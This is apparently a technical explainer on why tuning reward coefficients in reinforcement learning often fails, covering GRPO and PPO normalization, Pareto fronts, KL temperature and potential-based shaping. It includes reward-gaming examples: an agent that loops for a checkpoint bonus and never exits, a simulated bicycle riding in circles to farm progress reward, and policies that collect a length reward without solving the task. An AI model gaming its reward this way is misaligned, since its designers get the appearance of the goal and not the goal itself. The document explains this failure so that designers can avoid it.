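# Why tuning reward coefficients often fails to control what a policy learns

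## How a weighted-sum reward trains a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule returns a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Designers often have several goals. Someone training a walking robot, for example, may want speed, low energy use and few falls. They write a separate score for each goal (a reward term), multiply each term by a number (its coefficient), and add up the results. If the robot walks too slowly, they raise the coefficient on speed and train again.

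Tuning reward coefficients is common practice, but it often doesn't have the intended effect. Changing a coefficient may do nothing, abruptly change the policy's behaviour at some threshold, or alter the influence of a different reward term.

### Policies, rollouts and returns

A policy is a rule, now usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Lambert (2026) starts with the example of a thermostat in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models. The state is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first the policy turns the heater on and off at random. After many attempts, it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold.

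A rollout is one sampled run of the policy from start to finish. Its return is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards usually shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted return, so a coefficient's effect depends on the discount factor as well as its size. Suppose a robot earns a bonus of 100 for reaching a goal after 200 steps and loses 0.2 for energy use on each step. Without discounting, the bonus is 100 and the energy penalties total 40. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bonus is worth about 13 at the start and the penalties about 17, so standing still is the better policy.

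This problem does not arise with language models, because the prompt is the state, the whole response is one action, and the score usually arrives once, at the end. Lambert explains that implementations therefore set $\gamma = 1$, and that one prompt with one response is a complete rollout.

### Why designers add the terms together

With $n$ reward terms, the usual reward is

$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

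where each $w$ is a coefficient that the designer fixes before training. The literature calls this linear scalarization; "weighted sum" is plainer. Its appeal is mostly practical. The standard algorithms need a single number to maximize, and a sum supplies one. Designers can write and test each term separately, and a new worry costs them one more line of code. The coefficients also look like a statement of priorities, and Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe weighting rewards to encode priorities as common practice.

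The weighted sums used in practice are often simple. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes a first version that was rewarded equally for giving the right answer and for putting its reasoning inside the required tags. That version mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for the next one the developers added a third term, the share of words in the target language, directly to the total. The new term slightly lowered performance, but they kept it because people found the output easier to read.

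*Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), which trains models to answer questions in other languages from English documents, also tunes its reward coefficients by hand. It starts with all three at 1, then lowers only the one for answering in the right language, to 0.5, to keep that term from dominating early training.

*OrderGrad* (2026) includes a baseline whose reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.2 times the response length as a fraction of a 3,072-token maximum (a token is a word or piece of a word). The length penalty is at most 0.2, so a correct response always earns at least 0.8 and a wrong one never earns more than 0. Yet the model trained on this reward performed badly and its output collapsed. Part of the reason may be that on a problem the policy solves less than a fifth of the time at full length, giving up at once scores better on average. But training updates the policy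 using only the few responses it samples, not the average over all possible responses, so the outcome also depends on the update itself.

### One policy-gradient step

Most of the methods discussed here are policy-gradient methods, and they repeat one short cycle. The current policy produces a batch of rollouts. The reward function scores each one. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, roughly the score it expected, and the difference is the advantage. It then nudges the network's parameters $\theta$ so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely:

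$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in state $s$. The gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes this action more likely. The size of the advantage $A$ determines how far the parameters move, and its sign determines whether they move in that direction or the opposite one.

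If every response to a prompt scores between 10 and 11, an update without a baseline pushes up the probability of every sampled response, and the useful signal is the small difference between the pushes. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action removes much of the noise without changing the average update.

Because the average score is subtracted from each rollout's score, a reward term affects training only when it differs between rollouts. If every sampled response earns the full length reward, the length term adds the same amount to every score and to the average, so it cancels whatever its coefficient. A large coefficient also cannot reinforce a behaviour until the policy happens to produce it, because a behaviour that no rollout contains has no advantage.

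### PPO, GRPO and the terms outside the reward

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which gets its baseline from a second learned function. This value function predicts the return from each state, and the advantage is the observed return minus that prediction. PPO also clips its objective. Once an action with positive advantage has become, say, 20% more likely than under the policy that collected the data, making it even more likely no longer improves the objective. Likewise, once an action with negative advantage has become 20% less likely, making it even less likely brings no improvement. On seven simulated robotics tasks, clipping at 20% gave an average normalized score of 0.82, against −0.39 with no limit on policy changes. Clipping removes the incentive for large changes but does not strictly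 prevent them, according to the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026).

For language models the value function is expensive, because it is typically another network about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped it and introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

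$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

When each response gets a single score, all its tokens get the same advantage. The original work sampled 64 responses per question, and *DeepSeek-R1* sampled 16. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the reward the designer wrote, sometimes enough to cancel a coefficient.

Training usually involves two more coefficients besides those on the reward terms. One scales the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference policy, normally the model before reinforcement learning. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The usual PPO set-up for language models subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, so it becomes part of the advantage. GRPO puts it directly into the training loss, outside the advantage. Doubling every reward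 coefficient therefore halves the penalty's relative weight in PPO but doesn't change it in GRPO. The penalty's coefficient was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, and Lambert reports that many later reasoning models dropped the penalty.

The entropy bonus discourages a policy from becoming certain too early. Entropy is high when a policy spreads its probability over many actions and low when it nearly always picks the same one, so a bonus for higher entropy keeps the policy exploring. Schulman and colleagues add the bonus to the objective with its own coefficient, separately from the reward.

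### A running example: correct answers under a length limit

Reasoning models tend to write long responses, and every token costs money, so developers often want correct answers in fewer tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models on about 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems with two reward terms. The correctness reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and the length reward is 1 if the response stays within 4,000 tokens; each is 0 otherwise. In what follows, the coefficient on correctness is 1 and the coefficient on length is $w$.

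Suppose the policy produces one response of each possible kind to a single problem. Subtracting the group's mean, and leaving out the division by the standard deviation for now, gives:

| Response | Reward, $w = 1$ | Minus mean | Reward, $w = 0.5$ | Minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, within limit | 2 | +1 | 1.5 | +0.75 |
| Correct, too long | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Wrong, within limit | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
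| Wrong, too long | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.75 |

In this group, changing the coefficient has the effect a designer would want. At $w = 1$, a long correct answer and a short wrong one receive the same total reward, and the update neither reinforces nor discourages either. At $w = 0.5$, the update favours the correct one.

On an easier problem, all four responses might be correct and one of them too long. The mean reward is then $1 + 0.75w$, so the long response scores $0.75w$ below the mean and the update makes a correct answer less likely. *SmartThinker* (2026) identifies this as a fault of fixed coefficients on length under GRPO. *LEAD* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation cancels $w$ when every response in the group is correct, so lowering $w$ does not weaken the penalty in such groups.

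### Three things a designer may want from a coefficient

"Control" can mean several things here, and much confusion comes from running them together.

The least demanding expectation concerns direction. Adding a length term, or raising its coefficient, should make responses shorter. This worked in the running example. Before training, 85.6% of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses to problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, were longer than 4,000 tokens. After GRPO training with equal coefficients, only 2.1% were, while accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2%.

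Raising a coefficient can also change behaviour a lot without improving what it is meant to reward. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained two language models to generate process models, which are formal descriptions of workflows, and put extra weight on one aspect of quality at a time. With Llama 3.1, the smaller of the two, the extra weight failed to improve the aspect it targeted, and output went from mostly following the rules of the notation to mostly breaking them. Qwen 2.5 ended up with better pragmatic quality (roughly, how easily a reader can follow the result) and worse syntax, whichever aspect got the extra weight.

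A designer may also want to use the length coefficient $w$ to set how much brevity the policy gives up for accuracy. When Liu and colleagues cut $w$ from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, the share of overlong AIME responses under GRPO moved by less than half a percentage point. It clearly rose only at 0.25. Their explanation is that brevity is much easier to learn than mathematics, and the length reward did reach its maximum within roughly the first 100 of 500 training steps in the 1.5-billion-parameter model whose training curves they describe. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that adding a length penalty to the task reward causes rapid shortening and a severe loss of performance at any value of the coefficient. It attributes this to the policy being able to collect the length reward without solving the task. The two explanations are compatible, since a reward that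 doesn't require success at the task is usually also easier to earn.

The hardest requirement to meet is a stated level, such as "no more than 5% of responses over the limit". Nothing in a weighted sum corresponds to the 5%. The designer has to guess a coefficient, train, measure and guess again, and the result may not work for another model or even later in the same run. Schulman and colleagues found it hard to choose one coefficient for the KL penalty that worked across problems, or within a single problem as learning went on. One of their remedies was to set a target for how much the policy changed per update and let the algorithm adjust the coefficient. The algorithm doubles the coefficient when the measured change is more than 1.5 times the target and halves it when the change is less than the target divided by 1.5. The starting value then hardly mattered, and updates far from the target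 were rare. Average scores were barely better than with fixed coefficients, at 0.74 for the best adaptive setting and 0.72 for the best fixed one, so hitting a target level does not guarantee better performance. Setting constraint levels on behaviour applies the same idea to the reward terms.

Changing a coefficient has clearly moved behavior in the intended direction in some cases and failed to in others. The size of the trade-off depends heavily on the task and the algorithm, and measuring it requires training runs at several coefficients. For reaching a stated level of some behavior, the useful evidence comes from comparisons between fixed coefficients and methods that target the level directly.

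### Kinds of evidence

Theorems about optimal policies establish what a weighted sum could achieve if training always found the best policy for it. They can rule out some outcomes for every choice of coefficients, but they do not cover what a finite run of PPO will find. Analysis of the update rules fills part of that gap by showing how much influence a coefficient has on a single step after normalization. Studies of training dynamics cover the whole run, examining which behaviours grow first and crowd out the rest.

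Controlled sweeps, which change only the coefficients and measure the trained policy, give the most direct evidence, though each one covers a particular task, model and algorithm, often with few repeated runs. Practitioners' reports cover far more situations under far looser conditions. They help identify which failures occur but are a poor guide to how often, because people seldom write up a coefficient that worked the first time. Some experiments replace the fixed coefficients with constraints, strict priority orders, or gated rewards, which count one objective only after another has reached a threshold. If such a method succeeds on a task that a thorough search over coefficients could not solve, the weighted sum itself probably caused the failure. If the search tried only two or three values, the designer may have missed a good one.

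## What theory says about the trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

Coefficients would be a crude control even if training always found the best policy for whatever reward the designer wrote. In that ideal case, sampling noise, clipping and normalization would make no difference, and a coefficient could affect behaviour only by changing which policy has the highest weighted sum.

### Plateaus and jumps

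Suppose a problem has two reward terms, task performance and safety, and only three available policies. Each policy is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. The coefficient is 1 on task performance and $w$ on safety.

| Policy | Task return | Safety return | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | $10$ |
| B | 6 | 5 | $6 + 5w$ |
| C | 0 | 10 | $10w$ |

A has the highest sum when $w$ is below 0.8, B when it is between 0.8 and 1.2, and C when it is above 1.2. Raising $w$ from 0.1 to 0.7 therefore doesn't change which policy has the highest sum, and neither does raising it from 0.85 to 1.15. Raising it from 1.19 to 1.21 doubles the safety return and cuts the task return from 6 to 0.

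The same pattern appears with any finite set of policies. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) plot each policy's weighted sum as a straight line, with the coefficient on the horizontal axis. In the example, the line's height at $w = 0$ is the task return and its slope is the safety return. The best achievable score follows the top edge of all the lines, which has a kink at each threshold where one policy overtakes another.

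Steeper lines are highest at larger values of $w$, so as $w$ rises, the safety return of the best policy either stays the same or increases. With more than two terms, raising one coefficient still never lowers the optimal policy's return on that term, though its returns on the other terms may rise or fall. If a term's return falls after the designer raises its coefficient, at least one of the two training runs did not reach its optimum.

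Real problems have many more policies. Ten states with two actions each allow 1,024 deterministic policies, and the steps from one optimal policy to the next can be small as the weights change. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every term and better on at least one. The outcomes of the policies that nothing dominates form the Pareto front. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, study problems with finitely many states and actions, judged by long-run average cost. They prove that neighbouring deterministic policies at the corners of this front differ in exactly one state. In their example, a sensor with limited energy decides when to transmit, and each corner is a policy that transmits once some quantity passes a cut-off. Raising the weight on energy use would shift that cut-off one state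 at a time, which is close to the smooth control a designer hopes for. Jumps are large when a single decision, such as which of two routes to take, commits the policy to a very different course.

On a plateau, other policies may also score nearly as well as the best one. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) proves that a limited set of language models can come close to the best weighted sum for every choice of coefficients. In the example above, A and C alone are enough to get within about 9% of the best score at any $w$. The gap is largest at $w = 1$, where B scores 11 and they score 10. But policies with similar weighted sums can behave very differently, and leaving out B would remove the only compromise. Kim and colleagues warn that someone who cares three times as much about helpfulness as harmlessness, and sets the coefficients to 0.75 and 0.25, may still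 get a model that doesn't behave as intended.

### Trade-offs that no coefficient selects

Suppose B is replaced by a weaker compromise that returns 4 on each term. Its weighted sum is $4 + 4w$. When $w$ is at most 1, the sum is at most 8, while A scores 10. When $w$ is above 1, the sum is less than $8w$, while C scores $10w$. No coefficient makes the compromise the best policy, so no search over coefficients will find it. Yet neither A nor C dominates the compromise, because each scores 0 on one of the terms.

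A graph with task return on one axis and safety return on the other shows why. All outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the coefficient sets the line's slope. The best policy is at the last available point the line touches as it moves outwards. That point is always on the outer edge of the convex envelope, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the points. With only A and C, this edge runs straight between them, along the line where the two returns add up to 10. The original B adds up to 11, so it lies beyond that line and the band stretches out to include it. The weaker compromise adds up to 8, so it lies inside the band and no coefficient selects it.

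Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with both. The owner may prefer the third site because it serves more clients. But if that site holds less of each mineral, it may not earn the most money at any pair of prices. The owner's preference is reasonable, but no weighted sum of the two quantities expresses it.

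It might seem that these jumps and gaps arise only because there are so few options. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, give an example with a continuous range of options where the problem is even worse. Their designer picks a number $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ and wants to minimize $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some level $\epsilon$. Think of $\cos x$ as the error on the task and $\sin x$ as the amount of unsafe behaviour. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the best choice is $x = \pi/6$, which gives an error of about 0.87 and uses up the whole allowance. The weighted-sum version drops the limit and minimizes

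$$\cos x + c \sin x$$

for some fixed coefficient $c$.

Their Proposition 3 shows that this always leads to an extreme. If $c$ is below 1, the only minimum is at $x = \pi/2$, where the error is 0 and unsafe behaviour is at its maximum of 1. If $c$ is above 1, the only minimum is at $x = 0$, where the error is 1 and unsafe behaviour is 0. If $c$ is exactly 1, the two ends tie. This happens because the sum is concave on this interval, meaning that it curves downwards like an arch, so its lowest point must be at one end. The sum is 1 at $x = 0$ and $c$ at $x = \pi/2$, and the smaller of these is the minimum. Every value of $x$ in between is a trade-off that no other value dominates, but no coefficient selects any of them.

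If the curves bend the other way, a coefficient works well. Let the error be $(1-x)^2$ and the unsafe behaviour $x^2$, both of which are convex. Minimizing $(1-x)^2 + c\,x^2$ gives $x = 1/(1+c)$, which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as $c$ grows. Setting $c = 1$ keeps unsafe behaviour at 0.25. Ramirez and colleagues prove more generally that when the task loss and the constraint functions are convex, and under some standard technical conditions, the solution to the constrained problem also minimizes the weighted sum for some choice of coefficients. It is hard to know which case applies, because checking whether the trade-off curve has a dent near the desired level requires knowing the curve there, which would already give the designer the solution.

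### What randomization adds

The argument above assumes deterministic policies, but reinforcement learning policies can be randomized, and most of the ones people train are. A policy that follows A half the time and C half the time has an average return of 5 on each term, which beats the weaker compromise on both. Once the comparison includes randomized policies, that compromise is no longer on the Pareto front, so a weighted sum should not select it.

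Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when there are finitely many states and actions, every policy on the Pareto front maximizes some weighted sum. They consider all stationary policies, which use the same action probabilities whenever they are in the same state, and show that the set of average outcomes is convex, meaning it has no dents. Earlier work had described these sets as irregular and blamed the weighted sum for missing parts of the front. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, show that the set is also a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. They also confirm that a weighted sum can miss Pareto-optimal policies if only deterministic ones are allowed.

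The set of achievable returns is convex because the returns, and the limits on what a policy can do, are linear in how often it takes each action in each state. A policy's return on a term is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the term's reward for that action in that state. For long-run averages, the main limit is that the policy must leave each state as often as it enters it. If two sets of frequencies satisfy the limits, so does any weighted average of the two, and some stationary policy produces it.

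The probabilities in that policy can differ from the shares in the mixture. Luo and Pappas give the formula for two policies that differ in one state. Suppose the first spends 10% of its time in that state and the second spends 40%. To get an outcome halfway between them, the mixed policy should take the first policy's action on only 20% of its visits to that state.

Alternating between actions can sometimes replace a random choice. Roijers and colleagues describe a problem with one state and three actions, which give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on the two terms. If the discount factor is above 0.5, alternating between the first two actions gives a higher discounted return on both terms than always taking the third.

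A language model samples its responses, so it is a randomized policy. If it could represent every probability distribution over responses, the convexity theorem would apply and its set of outcomes would be convex, even if the mapping from the network's parameters to its returns was not. This seems to conflict with *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which argues that fixed coefficients provably miss non-convex parts of the Pareto front, and that this matters especially for language models because that mapping is highly non-convex. A non-convex mapping makes the best policy harder to find, and a real network may be unable to represent some mixtures, which could make parts of the front non-convex. The paper's better results with changing coefficients are therefore evidence about training, and don't show that a weighted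 sum couldn't reach the best trade-offs.

### Ties at the threshold

Randomization makes (5, 5) an optimal outcome for a weighted sum, but the designer can't single it out by choosing $w$. With only A and C to mix, pure A is best at $w = 0.99$ and pure C is best at $w = 1.01$. At exactly $w = 1$, every mixture scores 10, including 90% A with 10% C and the reverse, so the coefficient doesn't determine which mixture training returns.

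The problem remains when the original B is added back. A designer who wants a safety return of 2 would need a mixture of 60% A and 40% B, which gives a task return of 8.4. That mixture is optimal only at $w = 0.8$, where it ties with every other mixture of A and B.

Lu, Herman and Yu point out that almost every choice of coefficients leads to a deterministic policy at a corner of the front, while almost all of the front lies between corners. Knowing the exact coefficients for a flat part of the front would not help in practice, because a tiny numerical error would move the optimum to a corner. Even without error, all points on that part would tie, and the algorithm would return an arbitrary one. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) shows that such ties also prevent a fixed weighted sum from reliably solving a constrained problem, even with the ideal coefficient.

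Other ways of combining the terms avoid the ties. Qiu and colleagues recommend Tchebycheff scalarization, which multiplies each return's shortfall from its best possible value by a weight and minimizes the largest result. For mixtures of A and C, the shortfall on the task is 10 times the share of C, and the shortfall on safety is 10 times the share of A. The largest weighted shortfall is smallest when the two weighted shortfalls are equal. With a weight of 0.3 on the task and 0.7 on safety, that happens at 30% A and 70% C, so here the weights directly set the mixture. However, the combined score is no longer a sum of rewards over time, which the standard algorithms rely on.

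A mixture may also not be what the designer wants. An average of (5, 5) can mean that half of all runs have a safety return of 0. A designer who wants moderate safety on every run might prefer the (4, 4) policy, even though the mixture has better averages. Roijers and colleagues say that flipping a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate. Szepesvári adds that randomized decisions are hard to explain or reproduce, for example in self-driving cars. In these cases the designer must again choose among deterministic policies, and a weighted sum can't select the ones in the dents.

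### How a KL or entropy term turns a jump into a slope

So far, the objective has included only the reward. Adding a KL penalty or an entropy bonus changes how adjusting a reward coefficient affects the best policy.

For a single prompt, the goal with a KL penalty is to maximize the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty's coefficient $\beta$ is often called the temperature. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the solution. Setting the derivative with respect to each response's probability to zero, while requiring the probabilities to add up to 1, gives

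$$\log \pi^*(y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} + \text{constant}$$

and therefore

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The best policy is the reference policy reweighted to favor high-reward responses. An entropy bonus has the same effect, except that the reference policy gives every response equal probability.

Suppose there are two possible responses, one like A that scores 10 and one like C that scores $10w$, and the reference policy finds them equally likely. The probability of the second response is then

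$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(w-1)/\beta}}$$

At a temperature of 1, this is 12% at $w = 0.8$ and 88% at $w = 1.2$. The sudden switch at $w = 1$ has become a slope, and each coefficient now gives one definite mixture. Lowering the temperature makes the slope steeper:

| Temperature $\beta$ | $w = 0.8$ | $w = 0.98$ | $w = 1$ | $w = 1.02$ | $w = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 49% | 50% | 51% | 60% |
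| 1 | 12% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 88% |
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | 12% | 50% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The rise from 12% to 88% happens within $0.2\beta$ of the threshold. At a temperature of 0.1, the designer would have to set $w$ within 0.02 of the threshold to get a real mixture.

The temperatures used to train language models can be very low. In the formula above, the 0.001 used for *DeepSeek-R1* would turn a reward difference of 0.01 into a 22,000-fold change in the odds between two responses. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that a coefficient of this size leaves effectively one solution. The proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) that a KL penalty prevents collapse onto a few responses does not contradict this, because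 it shows only that every response keeps a probability above zero if the reference policy gives it one. A response with a probability of one in a billion will almost never be sampled. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximizing expected reward pushes the policy towards a single outcome and the KL penalty only counteracts that push, so its strength needs careful tuning.

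A badly chosen coefficient also does more harm at a low temperature. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that as the temperature falls, the policy concentrates on the responses that score best under the training coefficients, even if those responses score poorly under others. A policy trained at $w = 0.7$ would settle on the response that scores 10. If the right coefficient turned out to be 1.3, the other response would have scored 13.

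The reference policy can also move the slope. GX-Chen and colleagues note that when two responses earn the same reward, training towards this optimum leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. If the reference policy gives the first response a probability of 99% and the second 1%, the second is still at 1% when $w = 1$. At a temperature of 1, it doesn't reach 50% until $w$ is about 1.46. The same coefficient can therefore lead to different behaviour in two models that start with different response probabilities.

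The overall size of the coefficients matters too. Multiplying them all by 10 has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 10, so it makes the policy more sensitive to the ratios between them.

Even with this slope, the policy doesn't favour the compromise in the dent. If a third response scores 4 on each term, again with equal reference probabilities, its probability at $w = 1$ and a temperature of 1 is about 6%, and the two extremes share the rest. Raising the temperature brings that probability closer to a third, but one of the extremes always scores higher, so the third response is never the most likely at any coefficient. It could become the most likely only if the reference policy already favoured it.

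Lu, Herman and Yu used the same smoothing idea in their algorithm, Concave-Augmented Pareto Q-Learning (CAPQL), which adds an entropy term to the reward at each step. They proved that each set of positive coefficients then has exactly one best outcome, which changes continuously as the coefficients change. They tested CAPQL on four simulated robots, with five training runs each and coefficients that were fairly close to equal. It had higher average returns than earlier weighted-sum methods, and its results varied less between runs than those of the strongest comparison method. On the one-legged hopping robot, stronger entropy terms made learning faster and steadier, but the strongest one they tried, 0.8, lowered the final performance because too much entropy pulls the policy away from the original goals.

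### When training misses the optimum

Real training runs may not reach the best policy. Kim and colleagues say that the exact optimum is generally unavailable in language model fine-tuning, and they measure their method against what the training procedure can achieve.

Small shortfalls in score matter most near a threshold. At $w = 1.3$, C is the best of the three original policies with a score of 13, but B scores 12.5. A run that stops at B gets 96% of C's score, with half the safety return the theory predicts and a task return of 6 instead of 0. Whether training ends at B or C may depend on where it started and which behaviours the policy learned first.

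This makes a flat response to a coefficient hard to interpret. Suppose a run at $w = 0.9$ produces A. The coefficient might be on a plateau, or training might have missed a better policy. A quick check is to score the policies from runs at other coefficients using $w = 0.9$. If one of those runs produced B, it would score 10.5 against A's 10, which proves that the first run missed its optimum. If nothing scores higher than A, the check is inconclusive, because every run may have missed the same better policy.

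## What theory says about reward shaping

Designers often add a reward term that they don't value in itself, a practice called reward shaping. For example, a robot rewarded only for reaching a goal may wander for a long time before finding it by chance, so the designer adds a bonus for getting closer. The bonus should speed up learning without changing which policy is best. One form of bonus can't change the best policy in theory, whatever its coefficient, but other forms often can if the coefficient is large enough.

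### A loop that pays

Picture an agent at a junction. It can take the exit, which pays 10 and ends the episode, or it can step to a checkpoint and back. Each arrival at the checkpoint earns a bonus $c$ and the step back earns nothing, so a looping agent collects the bonus every second step. With a discount factor of 0.95, looping forever is worth

$$c\,(1 + 0.95^2 + 0.95^4 + \dots) = \frac{c}{1 - 0.9025} \approx 10.3c$$

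Once $c$ passes about 0.98, this is more than 10 and the best policy never takes the exit. The value of looping for a while and then leaving always lies between the other two, so it never beats both. A designer who raises $c$ from 0.9 to 1, hoping for a few more visits to the checkpoint, makes the best policy one that never reaches the goal.

The problem is worse without discounting. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give the example of a bicycle that receives −1 on every step and 100 at the goal. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction makes a step forward worth 2 and a step back worth −1. Each round trip then gains 1, and the bicycle can repeat it without limit, so no goal reward is large enough to outweigh it.

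The example comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they explain that their first reward function rewarded progress towards the goal but didn't penalise riding away from it. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned the reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

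### Paying for changes in a potential

The remedy is to charge the agent for going back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pay the discounted change in potential on each step from $s$ to the next state $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Their theorem shows that adding $F$ to the reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. The potential can be any bounded function of the state, as long as it stays fixed during training and $F$ uses the task's discount factor. Without discounting, every policy must also eventually reach a final state with no further rewards.

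The proof adds up the shaping rewards along a rollout:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) + \dots$$

The first bracket contains $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second, once multiplied out, contains $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. Every later potential cancels in the same way, so after $T$ steps only the two ends remain:

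$$\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

With $\gamma$ below 1, the first part shrinks to zero as the rollout goes on. Shaping therefore adds $-\Phi(s_0)$ to the return of every policy that starts in $s_0$, so the ranking of policies and the gaps between their returns stay the same.

In the loop example, a designer can give a reward of $c$ for reaching the checkpoint by setting the junction's potential to 0 and the checkpoint's to $c/0.95$. The step back then subtracts $c/0.95$, which discounting reduces to exactly $c$ because the step comes one step later. Each lap therefore gains nothing, whatever the value of $c$. Waiting at the checkpoint gains nothing either, because each step there loses 5% of the checkpoint's potential, and over time the discounted losses add up to $c$. Taking the exit still gives a reward of 10.

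Multiplying $F$ by a coefficient is the same as multiplying $\Phi$ by it, and the theorem holds for every potential. Coefficients of 0.01, 100 and −100 therefore all leave the same policies optimal. If we graph each policy's weighted sum against the coefficient, we get a line whose slope is the policy's return on the shaping term. A potential-based term gives all the lines the same slope, so they never cross. With other terms, the slopes can differ. A policy that earns less on the task than the task-optimal policy but more from the bonus has the higher weighted sum once the coefficient exceeds the difference in task return divided by the difference in bonus return. For the loop, that threshold is 10/10.3, or about 0.97.

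Ng and colleagues also proved that any change other than potential-based shaping or rescaling the whole reward by a positive constant can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment. Other bonuses can still be safe in particular environments. For example, if the checkpoint lay on the only route to the goal and the agent could not turn back, a plain bonus there would be safe at any positive size. But the designer would have to know this about the environment, whereas potential-based shaping requires no such knowledge.

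### Potentials at the end of an episode

Most training episodes end after a limited number of steps, so the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ does not shrink to zero. It depends on where the rollout ended, and therefore on what the agent did. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how this breaks the guarantee, using an agent that chooses between two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the shaped reward is $1000\gamma$ for entering the first and $100 + 10\gamma$ for entering the second, so the agent prefers the state with zero reward for any discount factor above about 0.1.

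The coefficient then matters again. With a discount factor of 0.95, multiplying this potential by anything above about 0.11 changes the optimal policy.

The solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state a rollout ends. An earlier proposal set the shaping reward for the last step to zero instead, but Grześ explains that differences in potential between the states just before the end can cause the same error. His rule also covers rollouts that stop at a time limit. The final state must then have zero potential, though the same state can keep its usual potential in rollouts that continue past it. Code that computes the potential from a robot's position will not make this exception unless the designer adds it.

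### Why the coefficient still affects training

The theorem is about which policy is best, and training may take a very long time to find it. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains what shaping does in the meantime. He studies Q-learning, which keeps a table of Q-values. Each entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. With shaping, the error it corrects is

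$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Grouping the terms differently gives

$$r + \gamma\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\big]$$

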